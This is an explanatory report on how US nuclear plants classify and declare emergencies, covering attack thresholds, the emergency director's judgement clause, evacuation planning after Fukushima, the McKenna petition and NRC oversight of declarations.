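Industry's main objection was that haste leads to wrong declarations. Some commenters wanted 30 minutes or even an hour for an Unusual Event, the lowest class, arguing that nobody outside the plant has anything urgent to do at that level. One wanted 20 minutes for an Alert.

The NRC kept a single limit for all emergency classes. Its best argument is that a crew doesn't know the class until it has finished classifying, so it couldn't know which deadline applied, and an accident may start at an Alert or higher. The agency also wanted to learn from how crews handle the lower classes, because plants rarely declare the higher ones and a crew that is slow with an Unusual Event may well be slow with a General Emergency.

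The scheme therefore sets a fixed time limit and accepts some uncertainty. NEI defines a valid indication as one that leaves no doubt, but the crew has to resolve any doubts within the 15 minutes. Neither NEI nor the NRC gives a crew more time because it is still unsure, so the limit favors declaring an emergency on a reading that nobody has disproved. False alarms and late warnings would both do the most harm at a General Emergency.

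Urgent safety work can still come first. Appendix E requires the "capability" to declare in 15 minutes, and NRC staff would accept a later declaration in a real emergency under four conditions:

- The crew was busy with something more urgent that protected the public.
- The owner could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause of the delay.
- The delay had no significant effect on measures to protect the public.
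- State and local authorities still had the chance to act.

One commenter wanted a strict requirement instead. The NRC thought this could keep operators from taking actions needed to stop the plant from getting worse. The NRC's conditions make it hard for an owner to blame a thinly staffed night shift, since the owner decides how many people work at night.

### Conditions that clear before the declaration

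NEI advises against declaring an emergency when a plant crosses a threshold for only a few seconds or minutes as a normal part of its response, for example while valves are changing position. Planned work that crosses an EAL is not an emergency either, if it goes as expected and stays within the plant's license.

NEI also makes an exception if an operator corrects the problem before the declaration. In its example, a pressurized water reactor shuts down, but the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators does not start. Their water level drops quickly until they cannot remove enough heat from the reactor. This meets a threshold in the barrier matrix. An operator then starts the system by hand, following the emergency procedure. If this restores cooling before the emergency director declares an emergency, the director classifies only the problems that remain.

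This exception is hard to reconcile with the ban on a grace period, since in both cases a repair prevents a declaration. NEI allows it only when the director was already classifying the event without delay and the repair succeeded before the declaration. The exception spares the public from responding to a danger that has passed. But someone reading the logs afterward may struggle to tell whether a director spent six minutes classifying the event or waiting for the repair. NEI (2024) dropped a separate passage on short-lived events from Revision 7 because it might confuse readers, and covered the main points in its guidance on transient conditions.

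Brief events can also be serious. When a commenter asked the NRC to exempt such events from the time limit, the agency answered that in some accidents, shutting down the reactor even a few seconds late can damage the core. Some EALs therefore have no minimum duration.

Sometimes staff discover that the plant crossed an EAL earlier but the condition has since ended. The owner then does not declare an emergency, but must report the condition to the NRC within an hour of the discovery and should also tell state and local authorities. An owner may withdraw its notice of an emergency if later information shows that there was none, but inspectors still judge the crew on what it knew at the time.

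### Raising, lowering and ending an emergency

When the plant meets an EAL for a higher class, it has a new 15 minutes to declare that class and then another 15 to notify state and local authorities. By then, managers in one of the plant's response centers may have taken over classification. They have more advisors and fewer distractions than the shift manager. The control room crew is still likely to notice a change first and can recommend a new class to those managers.

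Appendix E sets no deadline for lowering the emergency class. The director may lower it when the condition behind the current class no longer exists and the plant meets any further site-specific requirements. The most serious EAL that still applies determines the new class. The director can also end the emergency, for instance by moving the plant into recovery. Waiting too long keeps responders at their posts unnecessarily, but sending them home too early would lose more time if the plant then got worse.

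## Declaring without an instrument reading: hostile action and judgement

The time limits also apply when the first indication is a guard's radio call or a warning from the NRC and every gauge in the control room still reads normal. NEI 99-01 covers such cases with EALs for hostile action, which depend on reports from the plant's security force or the NRC. It also has a clause at each emergency class that lets the emergency director declare an emergency that no other EAL describes.

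### Why attacks needed their own thresholds

American plants have three security zones, one inside another. The owner controlled area is the company's land around the plant. The protected area lies within the security fence, and the vital areas inside it contain the equipment that keeps the reactor safe.

Before 2005, plants had thresholds for attacks, but these raised the emergency class mainly after intruders had got well inside or damaged something. In Bulletin 2005-02, the NRC (2005) listed the thresholds it wanted to replace. Under NEI 99-01, a hostile force inside the protected area was an Alert, and it became a Site Area Emergency only when it entered a vital area. In the 1992 industry scheme, a bomb found inside the fence but outside the vital areas was an Unusual Event. An explosion was an Alert if it affected the systems needed to shut the reactor down safely.

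This approach suits accidents. When one pump fails, another usually takes over, and the crew can monitor the plant to see how serious the problem is. But attackers choose what to destroy and may also target the backup. They can move quickly, and a second aircraft may follow the first. If the plant waits for its instruments to show damage, the police and the counties lose time they could have used to help.

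The NRC wanted earlier declarations during an attack because the plant would need help immediately and nobody can tell at the start how much damage the attackers will do. It did not expect an attack to cause a larger or faster release than the accidents that plants already planned for.

### From a bulletin to a rule

The first change came in February 2002, when the NRC ordered the owners of all 104 commercial reactors to tighten security. The NRC later said the order required EALs that provided "an anticipatory response to a credible threat." NRC staff then worked with NEI on a fuller scheme, according to the agency's *Background Information in Support of Staff Recommendations*. They recommended asking plants to adopt it voluntarily.

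The bulletin followed on July 18, 2005. Owners had to answer its questions in writing, under oath, within 30 days, but they did not have to make the changes it described. Besides new EALs, the NRC asked about four other matters:

- **Calls to the NRC.** Owners could take up to an hour to report a security event. The NRC wanted a call within about 15 minutes of discovery, so that it could warn other plants in case the attack was one of several.
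- **Protecting staff.** At an Alert, plants normally assemble their workers and account for them. If an airliner is approaching, it may be safer for them to scatter or take shelter.
- **Calling in responders.** Some owners planned to wait until the site was secure. The NRC preferred to send people to another building nearby, so that they would be ready.
- **Drills.** An attack could leave the plant in a very different condition from the accidents that staff usually practiced.

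Several state emergency management agencies objected that the NRC had not considered how the changes would affect preparedness outside the plant.

Plants adopted the new thresholds using an NEI white paper that the NRC endorsed in July 2006, and Revision 5 added them to the generic scheme in 2008. In 2009 the NRC proposed making the voluntary measures mandatory. It accepted that other security requirements already protected the public adequately, but argued that the change would still improve preparedness substantially. The final rule of November 2011 amended Appendix E. Since June 2012, the appendix has required every power reactor's EALs to cover hostile action that may harm the plant. Most owners had made the changes by then, so the rule's main effect was to prevent them from reversing those changes.

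### The present ladder

In the bulletin, the NRC defined hostile action as an act against a plant or its staff that uses violent force to destroy equipment, take hostages or intimidate the owner. The definition leaves out civil disobedience and crimes that are not part of a concerted attack. Fights between employees, stray shots from hunters and accidental crashes of small planes do not count.

The bulletin moved the higher classes outward by one zone. The table lists the thresholds in Revision 7, but the details for an Unusual Event come from the bulletin.

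| Class | What has happened | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | A security event that could reduce plant safety; or a credible threat against this particular site; or an aircraft threat more than 30 minutes away | The security shift supervisor, using criteria in the plant's security plan; the NRC for aircraft |
| Alert | Hostile action in the owner controlled area; or a threat of aircraft attack within 30 minutes | The security shift supervisor; the NRC for aircraft |
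| Site Area Emergency | Hostile action in the protected area | The security shift supervisor |
| General Emergency | No separate threshold for hostile action since Revision 7 | The emergency director, from the judgement clause or other EALs |

The security shift supervisor leads the guards on duty and is trained to confirm that an attack is happening, which the control room may have no other way of knowing. The criteria are in a secret security plan, but the emergency plan is public. NEI therefore lets owners refer to security events by number, without describing them, so that an attacker cannot learn from the EALs what the guards are watching for. This also prevents members of the public who read the plan from knowing what would trigger those declarations.

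The NRC's operations center calls the plant about a threat from the air, sometimes with details of the plane from NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command. Plant staff then validate the warning using a set procedure. If an aircraft has already hit the site, it may be unclear whether the crash was deliberate. NEI expects NORAD, the FBI, the Federal Aviation Administration or the NRC to determine this, but tells directors not to delay the declaration unduly while they wait.

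The 30-minute threshold for an Alert leaves little time to warn the counties. Suppose the NRC calls at 9:00 a.m. about a hijacked airliner 50 minutes away, which makes the event an Unusual Event. At 9:20 the plane is 30 minutes away, which meets the threshold for an Alert. At 9:50 it hits a building in the protected area, which is a Site Area Emergency regardless of the damage. If the crew took the full 15 minutes to declare the Alert and another 15 to notify the counties, the call would go out as the plane hit. The earlier Unusual Event is valuable because, with the same delays, the counties would hear of the threat by 9:30.

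### An intruder at Three Mile Island

A Site Area Emergency declared before these changes shows how hard it can be to identify an attack. Shortly before 7 a.m. on February 7, 1993, a man drove onto the Three Mile Island site, through a gate into the protected area, and through a metal door into the turbine building of Unit 1. The plant declared a Site Area Emergency soon afterward. Guards took about four hours to find the man, who was hiding in the building. He was unarmed and had not damaged any safety equipment.

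For those four hours, nobody at the plant could rule out a bomb in the car or other intruders. The guards could see that someone had driven into the protected area by force, which would give a security supervisor today good reason to report hostile action. In hindsight, the event might not meet today's definition of hostile action, since one troubled man acting alone is hardly a concerted attack. But if plants had to establish intent first, they would often declare only after the danger had passed.

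### The judgement clause

If the supervisor in such a case had decided that the act was not hostile, the emergency director could still have declared an emergency under the judgement clause. This clause appears at every emergency class, and in Revision 6 it always begins "Other conditions exist which in the judgment of the Emergency Director". The rest repeats the definition of the class. An Unusual Event requires "a potential degradation of the level of safety of the plant", and an Alert requires an "actual or potential substantial degradation". A Site Area Emergency requires "actual or likely major failures of plant functions" that protect the public. A General Emergency requires actual or imminent severe core damage that could also breach containment, or hostile action that has taken physical control of the plant away from its staff. At the three lower classes, a security threat or hostile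 action can qualify instead. Every version keeps the definition's wording on expected releases.

According to NEI, the clause is for unanticipated conditions that no other entry addresses explicitly. To declare an Alert under it, the director has to believe that the situation fits the definition of an Alert, not just that it feels serious. Inspectors and colleagues can check the decision against that definition. Once the director decides that the situation meets the definition, the plant must declare an Alert, as it must when any other Alert EAL is met.

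In Revision 7, NEI added the shift manager's title to the clause for clarity. It also deleted the barrier matrix's row for "other indications" chosen by each plant, because plants seldom used it. The director's judgement is now the only general fallback in the matrix.

### North Anna, August 2011

A shift manager used this kind of judgement at the North Anna plant in Virginia on August 23, 2011. A magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck at 1:51 p.m., cut off grid power and caused both reactors to shut down automatically. Twelve minutes later the plant declared an Alert. The owner's account, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 12, 2011* (2011), gives the basis as "Shift Manager judgment, due to significant seismic activity on the site."

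An NRC press release at the time linked the Alert to the loss of grid power instead, as did *EO Call monitoring notes for John Thorp/ Sher Bahadur Nighttime EO* (King, 2011), an internal NRC email sent that afternoon. The owner's account fits the generic scheme better, because losing the grid alone is only an Unusual Event, and only after 15 minutes. The power loss may well have influenced the shift manager, but it would not have required an Alert at 2:03.

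The measurements took much longer. Staff retrieved the data from the plant's seismic instruments and sent them to the manufacturer for analysis. On August 26, the first review found that the shaking might have exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand, and on September 9 the owner confirmed that it had. An EAL that depended on this analysis would have been useless on the day of the earthquake.

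The shift manager's decision to declare an Alert was reasonable, even though inspections had found no significant damage to safety equipment by September 9. At 2:03 p.m. both reactors had just shut down, the plant depended on its own diesel generators, and nobody had yet inspected the pipes and pumps. A "potential substantial degradation" of safety describes that situation well. The plant got its grid power back at about 5:40 p.m., but it kept the Alert until about 11 a.m. the next day and ended the emergency at 1:15 p.m.

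Plants also applied written thresholds that week without needing an instrument reading. King recorded that nine other plants had declared Unusual Events because of the same earthquake. A magnitude 4.5 aftershock hit North Anna at 1:08 a.m. on August 25. In a message titled *NAPS Thurs morning status*, Kolcum (2011), the NRC's senior resident inspector, reported that the plant had declared an Unusual Event because people in the control room felt the shaking and the US Geological Survey confirmed it. If that threshold was already in force two days earlier, as it presumably was, the first earthquake called for at least an Unusual Event, and the plant used judgement to declare one class higher.

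### Fixed rules and discretion

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Most EALs are rules, and the judgement clause is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Rules are therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

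Serious reactor accidents are rare and differ from one another, which on this reasoning counts against writing rules for them. But a court can take months to decide what was reasonable, while a shift manager has 15 minutes and may also be trying to keep a reactor cool. Applying a standard in those conditions is unusually hard, and mistakes can harm people outside the plant. Writing the rules also takes less work than it seems, because NEI writes one generic set for the whole industry.

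Rules also give a declaration the same meaning everywhere, whoever is on duty. In 1979 the industry's trade association wanted staff to judge each accident on its own, but by 2015 the industry was telling the NRC that it wanted EALs to be as objective and measurable as reasonably achievable. It was responding to a suggestion that attacks should lead to a General Emergency if fuel damage was likely within four hours. The industry argued that directors might disagree about whether damage was likely in that time.

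A rule also protects the person who has to make an unwelcome decision. A shift manager who declares an emergency after 15 minutes without power can cite the EAL, but one who declares on judgement may have to explain to the company's executives why the county opened its emergency center for nothing. This makes it tempting to wait for a conclusive reading, and discretion gives the manager a defensible reason to wait.

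In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained that every rule rests on a generalization, so it covers some cases it should not and misses others it should cover. The threshold for hostile action in the protected area could cover a harmless man in a car, and a threshold based on seismic data could miss a damaging earthquake until the data arrive. The judgement clause helps only with missed cases, because a director can use it to declare an emergency but not to ignore an EAL that the plant has met.

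### Can the clause only add declarations?

On its face, the judgement clause does not let officials avoid doing what they dislike, which is the usual objection to discretion. If every director ignored the clause, the other EALs would still apply, and the public would be no worse off than without it. The clause can cause unnecessary declarations, which matter most at a General Emergency. At that level, the director must expect a release above the EPA guides, so a vague worry is not enough.

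Other judgements in the scheme can prevent or delay a declaration. The crew decides whether a reading is valid, and the security supervisor decides whether an act is hostile. A mistake by either can keep the plant in too low a class. The director could then use the clause to raise the class, but only after recognizing the mistake.

It is also hard for inspectors to show that a director should have used the clause. Plant records can prove that a bus had no power for 15 minutes, but they cannot easily prove that the director ought to have believed safety had substantially degraded.

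The clause can also reduce the number of required declarations if the scheme's writers rely on it when they delete other thresholds. This happened with a threshold for attacks. Revision 6 required a General Emergency if there was hostile action in the protected area and either staff could no longer control the nuclear reaction, core cooling or heat removal, or damage to used fuel had occurred or was imminent. NEI deleted this entry from Revision 7 after the NRC agreed that plants could do without it.

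The NRC had watched many drills based on attacks and found that overlapping thresholds confused the people deciding on a General Emergency. It considered the entry redundant because other EALs covered the same events. The EALs for low water in the used-fuel pool and for offsite doses apply whatever the cause. But for a loss of physical control, the only General Emergency entry the NRC named was the judgement clause.

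The evidence from drills is a good reason to simplify the scheme, but the deletion has a drawback. If attackers seize the controls while the fuel is still cool, the barrier and dose thresholds may not yet require a General Emergency. To declare one, the director has to decide that the plant fits the definition, including the part about expected releases. Under Revision 6, the report of an attack and the loss of one safety function would have been enough. The industry had proposed an alternative for the reactor that combined hostile action in the protected area with a potential loss of the fuel cladding. This would have kept a written threshold for a General Emergency, but the plant would have had to wait for signs that the fuel was in danger.

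## From declaration to sheltering and evacuation

A given emergency class starts the same planned response whether the declaration comes from an instrument reading, a guard's report or the emergency director's judgement. The people who receive the call can begin work before anyone has fully explained what went wrong.

### What each class sets in motion

The plant's owner keeps several emergency centers ready. Engineers in the technical support center advise the control room, and the operations support center sends out repair teams. Managers in the emergency operations facility, which is often some miles from the plant, take over dose projections and contact with the authorities. The table shows a typical arrangement, though some owners open every center at an Alert.

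| Class | At the plant | State and counties | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | The shift crew handles the problem and calls in anyone it needs | Receive the notification | Carries on as normal |
| Alert | On-call staff open the technical and operations support centers, and the data link to the NRC starts within an hour | Put key officials on standby | Usually carries on as normal |
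| Site Area Emergency | Staff fill all the centers, and teams go out to measure radiation | Staff their own emergency centers | May hear sirens; schools and parks may close |
| General Emergency | The same, and the plant recommends how to protect the public | Decide what people should do, and alert them | Shelters or evacuates in the areas that officials name |

The current guidance on these public measures is the 2011 edition of Supplement 3 to NUREG-0654, NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*. It describes early steps that many counties plan for a Site Area Emergency, such as preparing hospitals and nursing homes for a possible evacuation and, in some counties, clearing beaches. None of the Site Area Emergencies between 1980 and 2011 needed these steps, but the two agencies still consider them prudent because a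 worse accident could leave too little time for them.

No American plant has ever declared a General Emergency under the four-class scheme, according to NEI. The last row of the table has therefore been tested only in exercises. Local officials have used the plans more often for hazards unrelated to the plants, such as hurricanes.

### The planning zones

For large reactors, officials plan evacuation and sheltering within about 10 miles of the plant. In a second zone, out to about 50 miles, they plan to test food, milk and water and to keep contaminated supplies off the market. Both distances come from a 1978 report by the NRC and the EPA (NUREG-0396), which considered a range of accidents and how likely each was, rather than only the worst one.

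Planners divide the 10-mile zone into smaller areas and estimate how long people would take to leave each one. They make separate estimates for day and night, and allow for weather, season, schools and hospitals.

After Fukushima, campaigners asked the NRC in the *Petition for Rulemaking to Improve Emergency Planning Regulations* (2012) to extend the 10-mile zone to 25 miles. The NRC refused, arguing in the Federal Register (2014) that the existing zones protect the public adequately and that officials could expand the response beyond them if necessary. But expanding the response would be harder than the original response, because residents farther out may have no sirens or evacuation leaflets, and officials might have to improvise as they did at Three Mile Island. The NRC's July 2026 proposal moves away from larger zones and toward zones scaled to each reactor's hazard.

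### A General Emergency step by step

When the plant notifies the state and counties of a General Emergency, it should also give them a protective action recommendation. The shift crew takes the recommendation from a written procedure without consulting officials first. Those officials should already have helped write the procedure, including its rules on traffic and weather.

The usual first recommendation depends on distance and wind. The compass has 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees each, and the recommendation normally covers the downwind sector and the one on each side of it. In the following invented example, the wind blows toward the east, and planners estimate that 90 percent of the people within 2 miles can leave in 90 minutes.

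| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The emergency director declares a General Emergency |
| 2:12 | The plant notifies the state and counties. It recommends evacuating everyone within 2 miles and sheltering people 2 to 5 miles away in the three eastern sectors. Everyone else in the zone should follow the news and prepare |
| 2:25 | Officials accept the recommendation, sound the sirens and broadcast instructions |
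| 3:42 | The 90 minutes since the notification are over. The core still lacks cooling, so the plant recommends evacuating the people who are sheltering |
| Later | The plant recommends action in other areas only if doses there could exceed the EPA guides |

If the crew had restored cooling by 3:42, the plant could have left its first recommendation in place while it checked for contamination.

The area within 2 miles of the plant is about 13 square miles, and the three sectors between 2 and 5 miles add about 12, for a total of 8 percent of the 10-mile zone. The real evacuation would cover somewhat more, because officials use the boundaries of their planning areas, which often follow roads or town lines.

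This approach is called staged evacuation. In many of the accidents the NRC modeled for a study of protective actions, it protected people better than evacuating everyone at once, because those nearest the plant got away sooner. The benefit was sometimes small, but moving fewer people also simplified the decision and required fewer police and reception centers.

Staging works less well if people outside the evacuation area also leave and block the roads. Planners call this a shadow evacuation. Parents who hear by cell phone that their child's school is about to evacuate may contribute by driving there before the buses arrive. NRC and FEMA advise officials to give everyone in the zone some instruction, even if only to prepare, because people who hear nothing are more likely to leave.

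If the wind often changes direction faster than people can leave, officials may have to keep adding areas to the evacuation. Repeated changes could make people stop trusting the instructions, so some plants include more than three sectors from the start.

### When people should stay indoors

Sheltering means going into the nearest suitable building, closing the windows and turning off heating or air conditioning that could draw in outside air. People at work or in a shop should stay there rather than drive home.

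The plant recommends sheltering first if something would impede evacuation. For example, police may not yet be directing traffic, particularly if the General Emergency is the first notice the counties receive. During an armed attack, officials may prefer to keep people off the roads. The control room crew does not have to find out whether snow has closed a highway, but should take a closure into account if officials have reported it.

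Sheltering can also be better in a very fast accident, in which the core has lost cooling and containment has already failed or been bypassed, so a large release could begin within about an hour. NRC and FEMA recommend immediate evacuation within 2 miles only if 90 percent of the people there can leave in 2 hours. For the downwind area between 2 and 5 miles, the limit is 3 hours. People farther downwind should shelter and leave when it is safer. If 90 percent of the people in the whole 10-mile zone can leave in under about 3 hours, evacuation is generally the best choice.

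These limits exist because a house gives some protection from a passing plume, while a car stuck in traffic gives very little. If people shelter, officials have to get them out of the contaminated area soon after the plume has passed. Heavy rain, still air or a temperature inversion, which traps the plume near the ground, can make evacuation the better choice.

The crew should use this procedure only if it can confirm immediately that containment has failed. Otherwise it assumes a slower accident and recommends the staged evacuation. If the assumption is wrong, people could be on the road when the plume arrives.

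Planners use the time needed to evacuate 90 percent of the population because the last tenth takes disproportionately long, often to secure farms or businesses. Others cannot leave without help. In a 2008 telephone survey, about 6 percent of residents in the planning zones appeared to live outside an institution and have a disability or similar need. Fewer than a third of them had registered with the local authorities, so officials may not know whom to collect.

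### What an automatic response gains and costs

Tying the response to the emergency class saves officials from having to ask what a reading means and what to do about it. The plant can make a recommendation at three in the morning without waiting for its own specialists or the governor's advisors. Exercises also become more useful, since everyone can practice the steps they would take in a real emergency.

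The drawback is that one class covers very different events. A General Emergency can be an accident with a badly damaged core and an intact containment, or one in which radioactive material is already blowing toward a town. In the 1996 draft of Supplement 3, NRC and FEMA preferred prompt evacuation near the plant for severe accidents with core damage, but plants and officials came to expect protective action in every General Emergency.

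The 2011 edition reduced this problem by making the initial evacuation smaller and giving separate instructions for fast accidents. But the plant still recommends moving or sheltering people before anyone knows whether containment will fail. The response is also easier to start than to stop, because the plant should consult widely before it lowers the emergency class, and even then only state or local officials can let people return home.

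The case for such speed rests partly on old calculations. The NRC's 15-minute limit for notification assumes that a release could begin within 30 minutes, a figure from its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC accepted in *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) that newer studies would probably not support that figure and that more time would be available. Officials could use the extra time to check whether an evacuation was worthwhile, but they would lose it if the plant declared the emergency late.

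### Deaths after the Fukushima evacuations

An unnecessary evacuation can kill people, and the clearest evidence comes from nursing homes near Fukushima Daiichi. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) examined the records of 715 residents of five homes, 328 of whom had been evacuated. After the accident, residents died at 2.7 times the earlier rate. The increase varied greatly between homes, and one had none. The distance residents traveled made no clear difference.

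That comparison could not fully separate the effects of the evacuation from those of the earthquake and the disruption that followed. In *Post-nuclear Disaster Evacuation and Survival amongst Elderly People in Fukushima*, Nomura and colleagues (2016) addressed this by including residents who stayed among the 1,215 people they followed from seven homes, 20 to 40 kilometers from the plant. Residents who did not evacuate had about the same death rate as before the disaster. Evacuation was associated with a death rate 1.8 times as high, and the first move with one 3.4 times as high.

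Neither study assigned people to evacuate at random, so differences between the homes may explain part of the result. But the effect was large, and those who stayed died at a normal rate, which is strong evidence that moving frail people in a hurry was dangerous.

Fukushima Prefecture has also recorded more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, which local panels attributed to indirect causes such as exhaustion and interrupted medical care. This figure is less useful for judging evacuation because it has no comparison group and includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami.

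Based on the EPA's estimates of cancer risk and of the dose that evacuation avoids, moving 10,000 people who would each otherwise receive 1 rem would eventually prevent one or two deaths. But if a tenth of nursing home residents die in a normal year and evacuation multiplies their death rate by 1.8, moving 10,000 of them would cause about 750 additional deaths in a year.

The calculation applies to a badly organized evacuation, and the home with no increase suggests that careful preparation can avoid much of the harm. It also has little bearing on healthy adults, who can usually drive a few miles safely. But it is a good reason to decide about care homes separately, rather than move their residents at the same dose and with the same urgency as everyone else.

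### The McKenna petition

Thomas McKenna, who had worked on emergency preparedness at the NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency, brought this argument to the NRC in June 2020, when he petitioned for rules to ensure that protective actions in a General Emergency would probably do more good than harm. He had helped shape the policy he was criticizing by co-writing the 1996 draft guidance. According to the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2020), he argued that some of the analysis behind the requirements was at least 40 years old and had overestimated likely releases.

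McKenna estimated how many deaths long displacement might cause for each death from radiation.

| Reason for moving people | Deaths from displacement compared with | General public | Elderly care home residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a General Emergency | Radiation deaths in a representative emergency | 12 times as many | 15 times as many |
| Projected dose above the EPA guides | Radiation deaths that moving people prevents | 24 to 600 times as many | 30 to 750 times as many |

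The comparison with deaths prevented is more useful because it weighs the harm of moving people against the benefit. A low number of radiation deaths could mean that the evacuation worked. The highest estimates are 25 times the lowest, so they evidently depend heavily on the assumed dose and circumstances.

The NRC received 14 comments from five sources. NEI and a private citizen broadly supported the petition, while two campaign groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Nuclear Energy Oversight Project, opposed it. One objection was that weaker evacuation planning would reduce what the industry had to pay after an accident. The NRC replied that a separate law sets the industry's liability and that this rulemaking would not change it.

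Another commenter calculated that a serious meltdown had happened somewhere in the world every seven years on average. The NRC answered that past accidents elsewhere are a poor guide to the risk at a particular American plant. McKenna's question is what people should do once an accident has happened, and knowing how often accidents happen does not answer it.

A stronger objection concerned the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), the newer NRC studies on which McKenna relied. They project slower accidents, smaller releases and essentially no immediate deaths. A commenter questioned their assumptions about equipment failures and the resources available to control an accident. The NRC defended the studies but acknowledged that they omit accidents in used-fuel pools and do not compare ways of protecting the public. The studies also assume that people take protective action,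 so their low death tolls alone cannot show that evacuation is unnecessary.

Opponents also wanted more attention to thyroid cancer and to the greater sensitivity of women, children and fetuses. This is a good argument against a single rule based on average risk, because radiation is more harmful to a young child than to an elderly care home resident, and a short evacuation is usually less harmful to the child.

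### The NRC's decision

In December 2023, Hanson (2023), in *Chair Hanson’s Comments on SECY-22-0083*, voted to begin a rulemaking because research since 2011 had revealed that protective actions could unintentionally harm the public. He also wanted the staff to stop the work if they found that its costs were not justified. The NRC announced its decision in July 2025, five years after the petition. It agreed to consider all four of McKenna's points:

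- Its requirements and guidance do not reflect the latest studies.
- Officials lack tools for weighing radiation against the harm of protective actions.
- NRC rules do not say that protective actions should do more good than harm.
- Displacement may kill more people than radiation, especially among the elderly.

The NRC did not accept all of this. It pointed to earlier studies in which evacuations from many kinds of disaster had saved lives, and denied that its guidance would cause excess evacuations or deaths. But those studies did not examine the effects of long displacement. A 2021 report for the NRC (NUREG/CR-7285) examined those effects and supported the claim that long displacement leads to additional deaths among vulnerable people and to other physical illness in the general population. The agency conceded that its current guidance does not explicitly account for these effects.

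The NRC's emphasis on long displacement may lead it to overlook the danger of the initial move. For nursing home residents near Fukushima, the first move was the most dangerous. Letting them return sooner would not have prevented deaths on the journey or in the first days afterward. Better transport and medical care might have prevented some of these deaths, and so might sheltering residents long enough to arrange both.

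The rulemaking also cannot change the dose at which the government advises evacuation. One commenter suggested raising it to 10 rem, and the NRC replied that only the EPA can revise the guides that set it. The NRC can still change what plants recommend before they have a dose projection, which is when the emergency class matters most.

The NRC gave the work medium priority. According to the NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a document setting out the case for new rules is due in January 2027, a proposed rule in September 2028 and a final rule in January 2030. The work does not appear to be part of the accelerated program under the May 2025 executive order, since it is not on the list in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which was updated in September. The NRC could revise its guidance sooner. NRC slides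 also list research on masks, ventilation systems and potassium iodide that could make sheltering safer.

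## How declarations are checked, and the record of late and wrong ones

The company that runs a plant decides whether to declare an emergency, and it also bears the consequences of declaring one. Fixed thresholds leave its shift manager little room to choose, but only if someone outside the company can find out when the plant crossed a threshold and nobody declared an emergency. The NRC checks declarations through inspectors based at the plant, drills and exercises, reviews of real events, and a score that each plant calculates for itself.

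### Who can step in during an emergency

The NRC cannot declare an emergency on a plant's behalf, because Appendix E gives that duty to the owner. If NRC staff think the emergency class is too low, they can tell the emergency director, advise the governor directly, and call their own specialists to the operations center without waiting for the plant. The agency can also legally issue orders to an owner, but this would be hard to do within 15 minutes.

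The NRC may not notice a missed declaration as it happens. The data link from the plant's computers only has to start within an hour after the plant declares an Alert. The link can help the NRC judge whether an Alert should become a Site Area Emergency, but the agency can't count on it to show that a plant should have declared an Alert.

Resident inspectors partly fill this gap. The NRC stations at least two of them at every operating plant, where they can enter the control room, read the logs and question the crew. But even if their hours never overlapped, two inspectors working 40 hours each would cover less than half of the 168 hours in a week. They would probably not be on site if an accident began at four in the morning, as the one at Three Mile Island did.

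Most checking therefore happens afterward. Inspectors compare plant records and the crew's account with the EALs, and work out when the information reached someone qualified to act on it. A serious event leaves many alarms, computer records and witnesses, so an owner would struggle to hide a missed Site Area Emergency. A brief event that met the threshold for an Unusual Event is much easier to overlook.

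### Practice emergencies

Real emergencies are too rare to show how well a crew classifies them, so the NRC depends heavily on practice, including the joint exercise every two years. For the April 2026 exercise at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, FEMA planned to send the NRC its evaluation of the public authorities within 90 days, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026). NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff during the exercise and then observe the owner's critique of its own performance. In the year between exercises, NRC resident inspectors observe three smaller preparedness activities.

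Under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), poor performance in a drill, such as picking the wrong emergency class, does not count against the plant's owner if the owner identifies it in the critique, but failing to identify it, or to correct it in time, does. This gives owners a reason to run difficult drills and be honest about the results.

The NRC also tracks a number called the drill and exercise performance indicator. The industry's reporting guideline, NEI 99-02, defines it over the previous eight quarters:

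Indicator = 100 × (timely and accurate actions) / (all opportunities to take them)

Each classification, notification and protective action recommendation counts as an opportunity. Most opportunities come from drills and exercises, but some come from real emergencies. The NRC rates its indicators and inspection findings by color, from Green for the least serious through White and Yellow to Red. For this indicator, 90 percent or more is Green, at least 70 but below 90 percent is White, and below 70 percent is Yellow.

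Suppose a plant has 200 opportunities in two years and gets 186 right. Its score is 93 percent, which is Green. If 60 of the 200 were classifications and all 14 errors were among them, its crews made only 77 percent of classifications correctly and on time. The indicator can hide this because notifications are more routine and raise the average.

Plants almost always pass. For *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff reviewed 25 years of results. From 2015 to 2024, every indicator worse than Green involved disturbances in plant operation, such as unplanned shutdowns, so no plant's drill score fell below 90 percent.

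Crews may be that good, since they practice often. But they also know that a drill will contain an emergency, and the plant's owner runs and scores most of the drills. At Three Mile Island, the crew did not know there was an emergency and had an innocent explanation for nearly every reading. A scenario with clear readings and a known start time doesn't test that situation.

The indicator also measures accuracy against the plant's own EALs, so if the owner has miscalculated a threshold, a crew that follows it in a drill still counts as accurate.

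### How often plants declare

Lochbaum's figures for 2013 show 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts. The United States had about 100 reactors that year, so this was a rate of about one declaration per reactor every three years. If five crews take turns in a control room, each would face a real declaration about once in 15 years. Many shift managers may therefore make their first declaration without ever having seen a colleague make one.

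Site Area Emergencies are much rarer. Those since 1990 include the ones at Vogtle in Georgia (1990), Nine Mile Point in New York (1991), Three Mile Island (1993) and LaSalle (2006). There has been no General Emergency since the four classes began, so nobody can calculate a real error rate for that class, where an error would do the most harm.

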